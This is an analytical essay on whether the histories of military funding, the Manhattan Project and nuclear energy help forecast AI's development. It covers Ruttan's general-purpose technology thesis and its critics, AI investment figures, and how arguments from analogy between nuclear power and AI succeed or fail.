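Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk. In June, before either ruling, the Pentagon's technology chief said the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete,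 according to MeriTalk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described plans to finish the classified part within weeks.

No company could have had this argument with the Army in 1944, because the Army owned the plants, the material and the bombs. But in 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb in war and warned of an arms race. Martin and Halina cite it in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* as evidence that technical specialists have little say over how governments use what they build. Anthropic had more power than the Chicago scientists, because it owned its model and could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon, unlike Groves, could turn to other suppliers. Three competitors sold similar products, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive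 the Pentagon of AI for long.

### Did the military make AI possible after all?

AI is now a test of Ruttan's 2006 argument that American military research and, above all, military purchasing had driven the development of most of the general-purpose technologies in which the United States leads. He also considered whether private enterprise could be relied on to produce new ones, and wrote, "The quick response is that it cannot!"

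One of his reasons was that the benefits of such a technology spread too widely for its developer to recover the cost. Suppose a technology costs 100 to develop and brings benefits worth 300, of which 60 go to the developer and 240 to firms in other industries that build on it. Society would gain 200, but the developer would lose 40 and so would not start. *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) draws on economic models in which private innovation of this kind is "too little" and "too late".

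The long wait for returns makes the problem worse. Ruttan thought that private investors almost never wait even ten years, but that most general-purpose technologies had needed several decades of support. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year values a dollar due in 20 years at about 6 cents today, while a government that can borrow at 3% values it at about 55 cents.

Military buyers got around both problems because they wanted the product for themselves and cared less about its price. They bought the expensive early units, manufacturers learned from making them, and costs fell until civilians could afford the product. Semiconductors are the best example. Bell Laboratories, a private company's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947, but by 1953 the Army was paying for about half of the company's transistor development. As late as 1960, defence buyers accounted for almost 80%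 of semiconductor sales. The Pentagon also insisted on a second manufacturer for the parts it bought, which spread the knowledge to new firms.

Computers and the internet have similar origins. The Army paid for ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1946, and its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The National Research Council found that the federal government funded the development of most early American digital computers. ARPA paid for the network that became the internet.

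Ruttan's critics mostly accepted these facts but disputed his conclusions. The economist Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, argued that Ruttan had followed each technology as it developed and never seriously asked how it might have developed otherwise. Civilians often had the idea first. Licklider published his vision of people and computers working together in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him, and Brauer finds it inconceivable that Licklider would not have pursued it elsewhere. The government could have given the money for computer networks to the civilian National Science Foundation. Military funding may even have done harm by drawing researchers away from civilian work, keeping results secret and locking in designs that suited armies. Brauer also pointed to "spin-ins", civilian technologies that the military later adopted, such as the shipping container.

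These alternatives are no easier to test than Ruttan's claims. Some are weak, such as the suggestion that passengers might now fly in airships if the First World War had not favoured aeroplanes. The history of AI gives Ruttan some support, because IBM was losing interest in the field just before ARPA began funding it. A civilian agency might have funded the work instead, but taxpayers would still have paid. Brauer's argument weakens the military part of Ruttan's thesis more than the idea that somebody had to fund the early decades.

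Robert Higgs made a different objection in a review that appears in Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*. He thought Ruttan had picked his six technologies because he already knew the government had been important in each. Cases chosen this way can show that successful technologies often had military support, but not how often military support leads to success. That would require counting the failures too, including Strategic Computing, which failed at least by its own main goal. Higgs also asked what else the same money and engineers could have produced. Ruttan had conceded that the cost to the rest of the economy was very heavy, but he never calculated whether the programmes' benefits outweighed it.

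The history of AI partly supports both sides. It fits Ruttan's history fairly well, though AI was not one of his six cases. Public money, mainly from the military, funded most American AI work for decades before AI became a large business. Today's models run on descendants of chips that the Pentagon once bought, and they learn from text on the internet. DARPA also funded the research project that led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and from 2004 it organised races that trained many of the engineers behind driverless cars.

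The ideas that finally worked in AI owe much less directly to military funding. After the perceptron, most of the Pentagon's AI money went into other approaches, and neural network research survived partly on civilian grants abroad. Large early sales did make graphics chips cheap and powerful, as one would expect from Ruttan's account of purchasing, but the buyers were video game players rather than the military. On this point, the history of AI supports Higgs, who called the military side of Ruttan's story "almost incidental".

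Ruttan's forecast did badly. In 2008 he expected historians of the first half of this century to write about incremental technologies rather than revolutionary ones, and he doubted that private firms would develop any revolutionary ones. The candidates he discussed were biotechnology, alternative energy and nanotechnology. Four years later the ImageNet result set off the present AI boom, which private firms have led since. Ruttan had acknowledged the difficulty of forecasting, admitting that in the mid-1970s he would not have noticed the commercial potential of DARPA's AI research.

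Ruttan did allow for an exception, writing in 2008 that private firms could originate a general-purpose technology "under the right conditions". His example was Bell Laboratories, whose director of research decided in the mid-1930s that vacuum tubes would hold back telephone switching and had a young physicist look into solid materials instead. Ruttan added that in the first decades after the war, weak foreign competition and friendly regulation had allowed a number of American firms to take a long view of basic research. Google was in a comparable position in the 2010s. It dominated internet search, made enormous profits from advertising, and could pay researchers for years without needing a product from them. Ruttan was wrong to assume that such firms had disappeared for good. His claim that private money comes late still holds for AI, because companies invested heavily only after others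 had paid for half a century of work, some of it unsuccessful.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were common enough by 2019 to prompt Martin and Halina's article, and they have since reached the top of the American government. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI system that can match people at almost any mental task). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation along with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright was visiting Oak Ridge, where the original project had spent most of its money on enrichment.

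In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use AI to speed up research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Genesis is much more modest than the commission's idea. It applies AI to science and relies on private companies for many of the chips and models, and the order could not provide new money because only Congress can do that.

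Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, although she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide more or less alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. The harm from a model would come later and less directly, through what other people do with it.

If a Manhattan Project just means spending a huge amount of money, AI already has one. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion between them that year, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them. That is roughly 2% of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion.

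| | Atomic bomb | Strategic Computing | AI investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US government | US government | Mainly four US companies |
| How much | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | About $650 billion planned for the year |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% in the peak year | About 0.002% a year | About 2% |
| How long | Three years of full commitment | Ten years | No end date |
| Goal | A bomb in time for the war | Machine intelligence, with three military applications | Many competing products |

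The 2% is a rough figure. It includes some spending abroad and some on warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI, but it leaves out every company except these four. Even if a third of the spending had nothing to do with AI in the United States, the rest would still be about 1.4% of GDP, more than three times the bomb's share in 1944.

The gap looks far larger in dollars than as a share of GDP. The bomb cost about $40 billion in today's money, an amount the four companies planned to spend in less than a month. But the American economy is many times larger than in 1944, so the share of GDP is a better guide to how much of its resources the country is committing. The whole bomb programme took about 0.75% of one year's GDP, and the companies planned to spend the same share in four or five months.

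Martin and Halina did not expect anything like this. They wrote in 2019 that investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project might come to AI worldwide "over the course of several decades". The most ambitious American public programme they mentioned was DARPA's, at $2 billion over five years. The Manhattan Project also cost about $2 billion, but in dollars worth about fifteen times as much.

Much of the spending goes on the same kind of construction as in the 1940s, when construction made up about two-thirds of the bomb's cost. AI companies are mostly putting up large buildings full of specialised equipment that need a great deal of electricity. The Pentagon is much less important to them than it was to chip makers in 1960, which could hardly have survived without defence orders. AI companies can do without theirs, since the Pentagon's four contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million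 in total, or about an eighth of 1% of what the four biggest investors planned to spend in 2026.

Private money also comes with different conditions. The Army never had to earn anything from the bomb, and Roosevelt could keep funding it as long as the war lasted. Shareholders and lenders expect a return, so AI companies can keep spending at this pace only while investors believe customers will eventually pay for it. The companies also compete, so several of them pay to solve the same problem and keep the answers from each other. The Manhattan Project funded duplicate routes too, but Groves could compare the results and move people and materials to whichever was doing better.

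Martin and Halina's other arguments have held up better than the one about money. They pointed out that the Manhattan Project could draw on decades of nuclear physics and had a narrow technical problem to solve, which was how to get enough of the right material and bring it together quickly enough. After the first test, everyone involved knew it had worked. Nobody has an equally good test for general intelligence, and researchers still disagree about what would count. AI developers have made a lot of progress without a full theory of why their methods work, so this has been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina expected. The lack of a clear test of success matters more for a government project, because officials need to know what they are paying for and when to stop.

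A government that wanted a real Manhattan Project for AI would therefore have to contribute something other than money. In 1942 the scientists needed funds and priority for scarce materials, and only the state could supply them. In 2026 the state could still offer companies faster access to land and electricity. It could also force them to pool their researchers and results, but it would then have to impose the kind of secrecy and control the Army imposed in wartime. Martin and Halina suspected that many people who call for such a project would be aghast at that part.

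## Is nuclear energy a general-purpose technology, and is AI?

Ruttan counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, though his reviewers disputed this. People often call AI one too, usually adding that it is the new electricity. If both are general-purpose technologies, the way nuclear energy spread through the economy might be a fair guide to AI. If only AI is, electricity is the better guide, and some lessons people draw from reactors and bombs do not apply.

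### Three criteria and a feedback loop

The three criteria for a general-purpose technology (wide use, continuing improvement and inventions in the fields that use it) come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg.

Such a technology is so important for growth because improvements in it and inventions by its users encourage each other. Suppose the value a hospital gets from computers is the quality of the computers multiplied by the quality of its own software and working methods. If both are 2, the value is 4, and raising the quality of the software and methods to 3 adds 2. If the quality of the computers is 4, the same change adds 4. Better computers therefore give hospitals more reason to develop better software and methods, and hospitals that have them buy more computers, which gives manufacturers more reason to improve the computers. When this happens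 across hundreds of industries, the gains can show up in the growth of a whole economy.

Economists disagree about whether a technology must affect aggregate growth to count as general-purpose. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, use six criteria, including that the technology has no close substitutes, but leave its effect on growth out of the definition. Their example is the laser, which shops, hospitals and observatories all use, often for things nothing else can do, but which fitted so easily into existing ways of working that it never disrupted the economy. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, whom they criticise, require a "protracted aggregate impact". AI could meet Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's definition years before it meets Jovanovic and Rousseau's.

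The category also has no sharp boundary. Bekar and colleagues accept that generality is a matter of degree and that a technology can become general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly did so between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can say in which year.

### Ruttan's case for nuclear power

Ruttan's case depends heavily on electricity. He credits the electricity industry with close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. Then coal-fired stations stopped improving much, because their boilers could not withstand higher temperatures and pressures. Many people expected reactors to take over and make electricity "too cheap to meter". If they had, every industry that used power would have gained, and nuclear energy could reasonably have been called a general-purpose technology.

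Ruttan himself acknowledged in 2006 that no alternative energy technology, including nuclear power, seemed to promise cost reductions large enough to make electricity "a leading rather than a sustaining source of economic growth" again. In 2008 he wrote that a general-purpose technology must keep improving in ways that lower costs in its own industry, yet a footnote in the same paper still lists nuclear power as one. That is hard to reconcile with his book, which reports that the cost of American nuclear plants of similar size had quadrupled, after inflation, in little more than a decade.

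Reactors did improve in other ways. American nuclear output rose by about 40% between 1990 and 2000 without any new construction, mostly because operators ran their plants better. But this kind of improvement is limited, because a plant cannot run more than 100% of the time.

Some technologies get past such a limit by switching to a different design. Propeller aircraft were close to their limits by the late 1930s, and then the jet engine allowed decades of further progress. The equivalent for nuclear power would have been the breeder reactor, which can make more fuel than it consumes. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors spent heavily on one type of breeder from the late 1960s. According to Ruttan, it was clear by 1980 that no breeder would be commercially viable before 2025. Funding for the American demonstration plant ended in 1984.

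Other industries were also waiting for cheap nuclear power. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers expected it to make hydrogen affordable as a fuel, since an electric current can split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The electricity never became cheap enough, which prevented the kind of invention that the third criterion requires.

Brauer found it "not clear in what sense" nuclear energy was general-purpose when it supplied 20% of American electricity and only 8% of the energy the country used. In the review on Mises Wire, Robert Higgs also thought nuclear power mattered less to the overall economy than aircraft or computers. Nuclear power had been on the market for about half a century by then, so its small share is stronger evidence than it would be for a young technology.

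### Medicine, ships and seeds

The many uses of nuclear science outside power stations make a better argument for Ruttan's classification than the one he relied on.

Hospitals use radioactive isotopes for tens of millions of scans a year. The most common one, technetium-99m, loses half its radioactivity every six hours, so suppliers ship a longer-lived isotope that decays into it. They get most of that isotope by splitting uranium in research reactors. Manufacturers sterilise syringes and surgical gloves with gamma rays from cobalt-60, which also comes from reactors. The rays pass through sealed packaging and kill the microbes inside. Plant breeders have produced more than 3,000 crop varieties by irradiating seeds to cause mutations and keeping the few useful ones. Archaeologists date old wood and bone by measuring how much carbon-14 is left. Reactors also drive submarines, aircraft carriers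 and Russian icebreakers.

However, much of this does not depend on fission. Carbon-14 forms naturally in the upper atmosphere. Breeders were already causing mutations with X-rays in the 1920s, and hospitals get some of their isotopes from particle accelerators. These uses belong to the wider science of radiation, which began in the 1890s and would exist even if nobody had achieved a chain reaction.

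Where fission does matter, it often has a substitute. Ethylene oxide gas also sterilises medical equipment, and nearly all merchant ships burn oil. The American nuclear cargo ship *Savannah* entered service in 1962 and was retired within ten years because it cost too much to run.

Ruttan reports that Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the American nuclear industry, speculated that without the threat of war, research would have gone ahead slowly and led to small reactors that made isotopes for medicine and industry. That technology would have been useful but specialised.

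### Fission makes electricity, and electricity does the rest

Bekar and colleagues suggest judging how general a technology is by imagining that it is gone and people must use the next best thing. Without electricity, semaphore and fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could replace computers or most of modern biotechnology. Without fission, the world would lose about 9% of its electricity. Coal, gas, water, wind and sunlight could make up the loss, though this would cost money and probably increase emissions, and every appliance would work as before. Australia, Denmark and Norway have never had a nuclear power station and are among the richest countries in the world. Military uses would be the hardest to replace, namely nuclear weapons and submarines that stay under water for months.

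The feedback loop also runs through electricity rather than fission. A better electric motor raises demand for electricity from every source, so it gives reactor makers no special advantage. Bekar and colleagues treat even the steam turbine as a separate technology that complements electricity, rather than as part of the general-purpose technology, and a reactor only supplies the turbine with steam.

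Bekar and colleagues count the railway and the printing press as general-purpose technologies because most of the economy needed them, even though each had a single use. A defender of Ruttan could make the same argument for nuclear energy. But railways could do something that canals and horses could not, whereas a reactor produces the same electricity as a coal plant.

*Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and nuclear energy is not among them. *Engines of power* (2023), by the political scientists Ding and Dafoe, classes nuclear power as merely dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. It is stricter than *Economic Transformations*, since it also excludes aircraft.

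| | Ruttan | *Economic Transformations* | Ding and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear energy | Yes | No | No |
| AI | Not discussed as one | Not on the 2005 list | Plausibly |

Ruttan's classification of nuclear energy as a general-purpose technology is best read as a record of what people hoped for in the 1950s. Nuclear energy might have become one if it had been very cheap, much as hydrogen fuel cells might have if they had been more efficient.

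### How widely people use AI

AI meets the first criterion more easily, since few technologies have reached so many kinds of work so soon. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the conversations. The data come from one company's users, and a conversation about a legal task may come from a student rather than a lawyer, so the 36% is a rough measure.

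AI has also kept improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. It estimated the length of task, measured by how long people took, that models could complete 50% of the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes by early 2025. At that rate, it grows more than tenfold in two years. Software tasks with a clear right answer suit AI well, so progress in other kinds of work may be slower.

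There is good evidence from science that AI meets the third criterion, inventions in other fields. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Biologists use the predictions to look for drugs and design new proteins. Two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

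In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically, and builds on the best ones. Models also take on work that used to occupy teams of specialists for years, as Anthropic's newest model did in formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

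Fission makes the same electricity as other power plants, but AI is more than another use of computers because it does things that ordinary programs cannot do at all. One objection to calling AI a general-purpose technology is that it has a close substitute, since people can do most of what they ask it to do. On a strict reading of Bekar and colleagues' criterion, AI would then fall short in many of its present uses. But electricity had substitutes too, and gas companies were still competing with it for household customers in the 1930s. Those substitutes disappeared as people invented machines that only electricity could run. AlphaFold suggests that AI has begun to lose its substitutes as well, since no number of laboratory workers could have found 200 million protein shapes.

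### Do the productivity figures show it?

Studies of individual jobs give mixed results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

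*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) found the opposite in a small randomised trial. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have changed so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is weak evidence about programming now. The programmers' mistake is still relevant, because many surveys of AI's benefits depend on people's own estimates.

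Effects on whole labour markets are harder to find. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

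Gains of this size would barely show in national figures. If half of a country's workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it to produce more, output per hour would rise by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

The same thing happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David found that the dynamo and the computer each took about 40 years to have a measurable effect. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the order of work.

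So weak productivity figures are little evidence against AI being a general-purpose technology, but believers in AI should be careful with this defence, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same in its early years as one that will. AI's breadth of use and scientific results are much better evidence. They are enough to make it general-purpose on Bekar and colleagues' approach, which does not include growth among its criteria. It is too early to say whether AI meets Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition.

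### How a general-purpose technology changes armies

Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces differently from weapons such as the submarine. A new weapon can change warfare as soon as one side has enough of it. In their account, the effects of a general-purpose technology come late, through many separate uses and partly through industry. Electricity took about half a century to change warfare.

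Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, rather than the super-weapon people had expected. Magazines between 1889 and 1911 had predicted electric shocks on the battlefield and rays that would blow up ammunition from a distance. Electricity also transformed the factories that supplied the military, and in the Second World War the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

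Adoption was slow even where the technology was ready. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In the years before the First World War, private employers paid American electricians about $100 a month, while the US Army paid a sergeant with similar skills about $40. No army could train and keep all the electricians it needed, so it depended on those already in the civilian economy.

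Russia's navy had excellent electric mines, and Japan sent a delegation to learn from its experts in 1877. But the country had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers, and this weakened its army. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

Ding and Dafoe also compare Russia's submarines with Britain's, to check whether Russia was behind in everything. The gap was smaller than in electrification. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in all, and Russia's best class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. A small group of specialists was enough to build a good submarine force, but not to electrify a navy.

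The comparison is clever, but it covers only two countries and two technologies, and Russian submarines relied on German engines. The argument about industry therefore has less support than the argument about delay, which is consistent with what economists found in factories.

Fission was much more like the submarine. Ding and Dafoe call its military uses "relatively bounded" because they were mainly nuclear weapons, although those weapons affected strategy in unpredictable ways. The United States used the bomb in war within a month of first testing it. A country can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

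For AI, Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that, on electricity's timetable, the full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks late, since American forces have already used Claude in a war. AI also runs on computers and networks that armies already own, while electricity needed new wiring and machines. Ding and Dafoe would reply that an army can have a chatbot without being transformed by it, just as buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. They are probably right that reorganisation takes longest, but 40 years seems too long, and they themselves cite evidence that the wait has been getting shorter.

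### Inferences that fail

If AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear energy is not, the bomb is a poor model for AI's effect on military power. On Ding and Dafoe's account, the advantage from AI would build up across logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing, whereas people who compare the two technologies often expect the first country to reach some level of AI to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. It would also depend more on a large supply of ordinary AI engineers than on a few brilliant ones. North Korea has built nuclear weapons with a small, poor economy, but it could not get the full military benefit of AI in the same way.

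One particular use of AI could still cause a sudden shock. Electricity was a general-purpose technology that spread slowly, yet it helped produce a fast-acting weapon, the submarine of the First World War, which ran on electric batteries under water. An AI system for breaking into computer networks might have a similarly sudden effect, but it would be a mistake to treat one such use as the whole technology.

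The halt in nuclear construction is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Reactors had one large civilian market, electricity, where they competed with coal and gas, so high costs could stop the industry. AI has many uses, and programmers and biologists will still use it if it disappoints law firms. These uses are not fully independent, though, because they rely on the same models and chips, and a steep rise in the cost of compute would affect all of them.

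Nuclear energy is also a poor guide to measuring AI's success. Terawatt-hours measure most of what nuclear power contributes to the economy, but AI companies' revenue may leave out most of AI's contribution, because the gains from a general-purpose technology go largely to the industries that use it. A forecast that compares AI revenue with reactor makers' sales could therefore miss much of AI's economic effect.

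## When can the history of one technology support a forecast about another?

Reactors depended on one large market and AI does not, so the halt in reactor construction is not a good reason to expect AI to halt. Forecasts by comparison often go wrong because the forecaster expects one technology to repeat another's outcome without checking that the cause is also present. Philosophers have studied such reasoning since Aristotle, and their work suggests a way to check for the cause.

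### How an argument from analogy works

In *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), Paul Bartha describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. Two cases, the source and the target, share some known features. The source has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target has it too, or has something similar. Here nuclear energy is the source and AI is the target. The conclusion is never certain, because two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in the feature being inferred.

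In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used an analogy with the Earth to suggest that there might be life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid did not know which of these similarities, if any, had anything to do with life.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, made this gap easy to see in 1966 with a table that listed the source's features in one column and the target's matching features in another. Each row shows how alike the two cases are in one respect, and the causal links within each case run down its column. Hesse held that a good argument needs causal links in the source between the shared features and the further feature being inferred, and no strong reason to deny that the same kind of link exists in the target. Reid could list similarities between his two cases but could not identify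 causal links within either.

To judge an analogy, it is more useful to know what causes the outcome than to count similarities. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was the better place for life, and the extra similarity between Antarctica and present-day Mars weakens the argument.

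In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. They conclude that the differences matter more because of particular ones, such as the large number of firms and countries that develop AI.

Bartha's own account requires that the source contain a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and that the target not lack anything this connection depends on. Other differences are harmless. For example, an AI model is software and a reactor is steel and concrete, but this affects only forecasts that depend on the material. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) similarly defines an analogy by the relations that two cases share, whether or not their parts look alike.

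Bartha also thinks Hesse's demand for a causal link is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity people made in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested, correctly, that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this thirteenth one, but they occurred together so regularly that the prediction was reasonable. He could also test it, and he called for an experiment to do so.

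The history of nuclear energy alone cannot show a regular pattern across technologies, and an experiment to test a forecast about AI would take decades. A forecast about AI based on nuclear energy therefore depends almost entirely on the causal link.

### A test for nuclear forecasts

An outcome in the history of nuclear energy supports a forecast about AI only to the extent that its causes are also present in AI.

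Nuclear history supports a forecast about AI only as far as the same cause is at work in both, and a forecaster is rarely sure what the cause was or whether AI has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outcome for AI looks 20% likely before anyone considers nuclear history. Historians are 70% sure that a particular cause produced this outcome in the nuclear case, and AI researchers are 60% sure that the same cause is at work in AI. Where the cause is at work, the outcome follows 80% of the time. The chance that the historians are right and that AI has the cause is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the probability otherwise stays at 20%, the forecast is 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 45%. That is more than double the original 20%, but well below the 80% a forecaster would reach by ignoring both doubts.

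The philosopher John Norton argues that there is no general logic of analogy and that each good analogy depends on some fact about the two cases. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, sunlight reaches mountain tops before valleys, so he concluded that the moon had mountains too. His inference worked because shadows form in the same way in both places. Each forecast that compares AI with nuclear energy needs its own, equally specific fact about the two technologies.

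Many comparisons aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin used the breeding of farm animals to argue this for natural selection, and he thought the analogy made his hypothesis probable only in "some very slight degree". Bartha distinguishes this use of analogy from the use that assigns a probability. The first can be enough for a scientist, but a forecast needs a probability. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, points out that analogies are generally weak arguments and that people tend to use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for better ones.

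### A forecast that passes and one that fails

Some people have proposed leaving most AI safety work until just before very powerful AI arrives, when the leading team could use its head start to do it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Ord rejected this idea because of the Manhattan Project, from which Soviet spies obtained important results despite strict security. Ord expects that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, leaving rivals close behind and very little time for safety work.

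The causes of the wartime leaks are fairly clear. Ideas are easy to carry, many people had to know them to do the work, and a rival state wanted them enough to run agents. One physicist, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The same causes are present in AI. Researchers at frontier developers have to know the methods they work on, they often move to competitors, and both companies and governments want what they know.

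The nuclear record is good evidence that important AI secrets will leak, and the main difference between the two technologies strengthens that forecast. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use the stolen design, while a thief who copies model weights needs only chips to run them. Ord's claim about the rate of leaks is less certain, because the rate depended on who happened to spy. Fuchs acted out of communist conviction, which is probably rarer among AI researchers, though competitors can also get researchers' knowledge by hiring them.

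The comparison gives much less support to the forecast that controls like those on nuclear weapons will keep dangerous AI in a few hands. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first atomic bomb, but Klyman and Piliero attribute much of this success to the gap between peaceful and military uses. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States aims to exploit this gap through nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives fuel for its light water reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium itself.

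Klyman and Piliero draw too sharp a line between civilian and military nuclear technology. Enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. They have no such measurement for AI, where a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Since the nuclear outcome depended on that measurement, the nuclear record does not support the forecast for AI.

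Even without this analogy, there may be other reasons to expect that dangerous AI will not spread freely. Klyman and Piliero themselves note that advanced AI needs chips that few countries can make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, however, argues that AI has no real counterpart to enriched uranium or plutonium, and that computing power is only the closest thing to one. Evidence about chips, rather than the number of nuclear states, would settle the question.

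### One history without a rerun

Even a careful forecaster can misjudge why nuclear energy developed as it did, because there is only one history to study. American reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s while construction costs were rising and growth in electricity demand was slowing. Nobody can rerun the decade with cheap reactors, or with demand growing at its old pace, to find out which mattered more. Ord acknowledged this problem. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the bomb, also warned about relying on a single case and on a historical record that may be biased.

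One partial remedy is to compare countries that chose different reactors, as Canada and the United States did. This separates some causes, but both countries went through the same Cold War and oil crises.

A forecaster can also pick the comparison to suit a conclusion already reached. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks that people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually find a comforting story. He suggests that people who invoke the nuclear arms race do so lightly because they know it ended without a nuclear war. His explanation fits less well when people who want strict controls on AI bring up Hiroshima, as they often do. They are not looking for comfort, but they too may have chosen the example because it supports the policy they already wanted.

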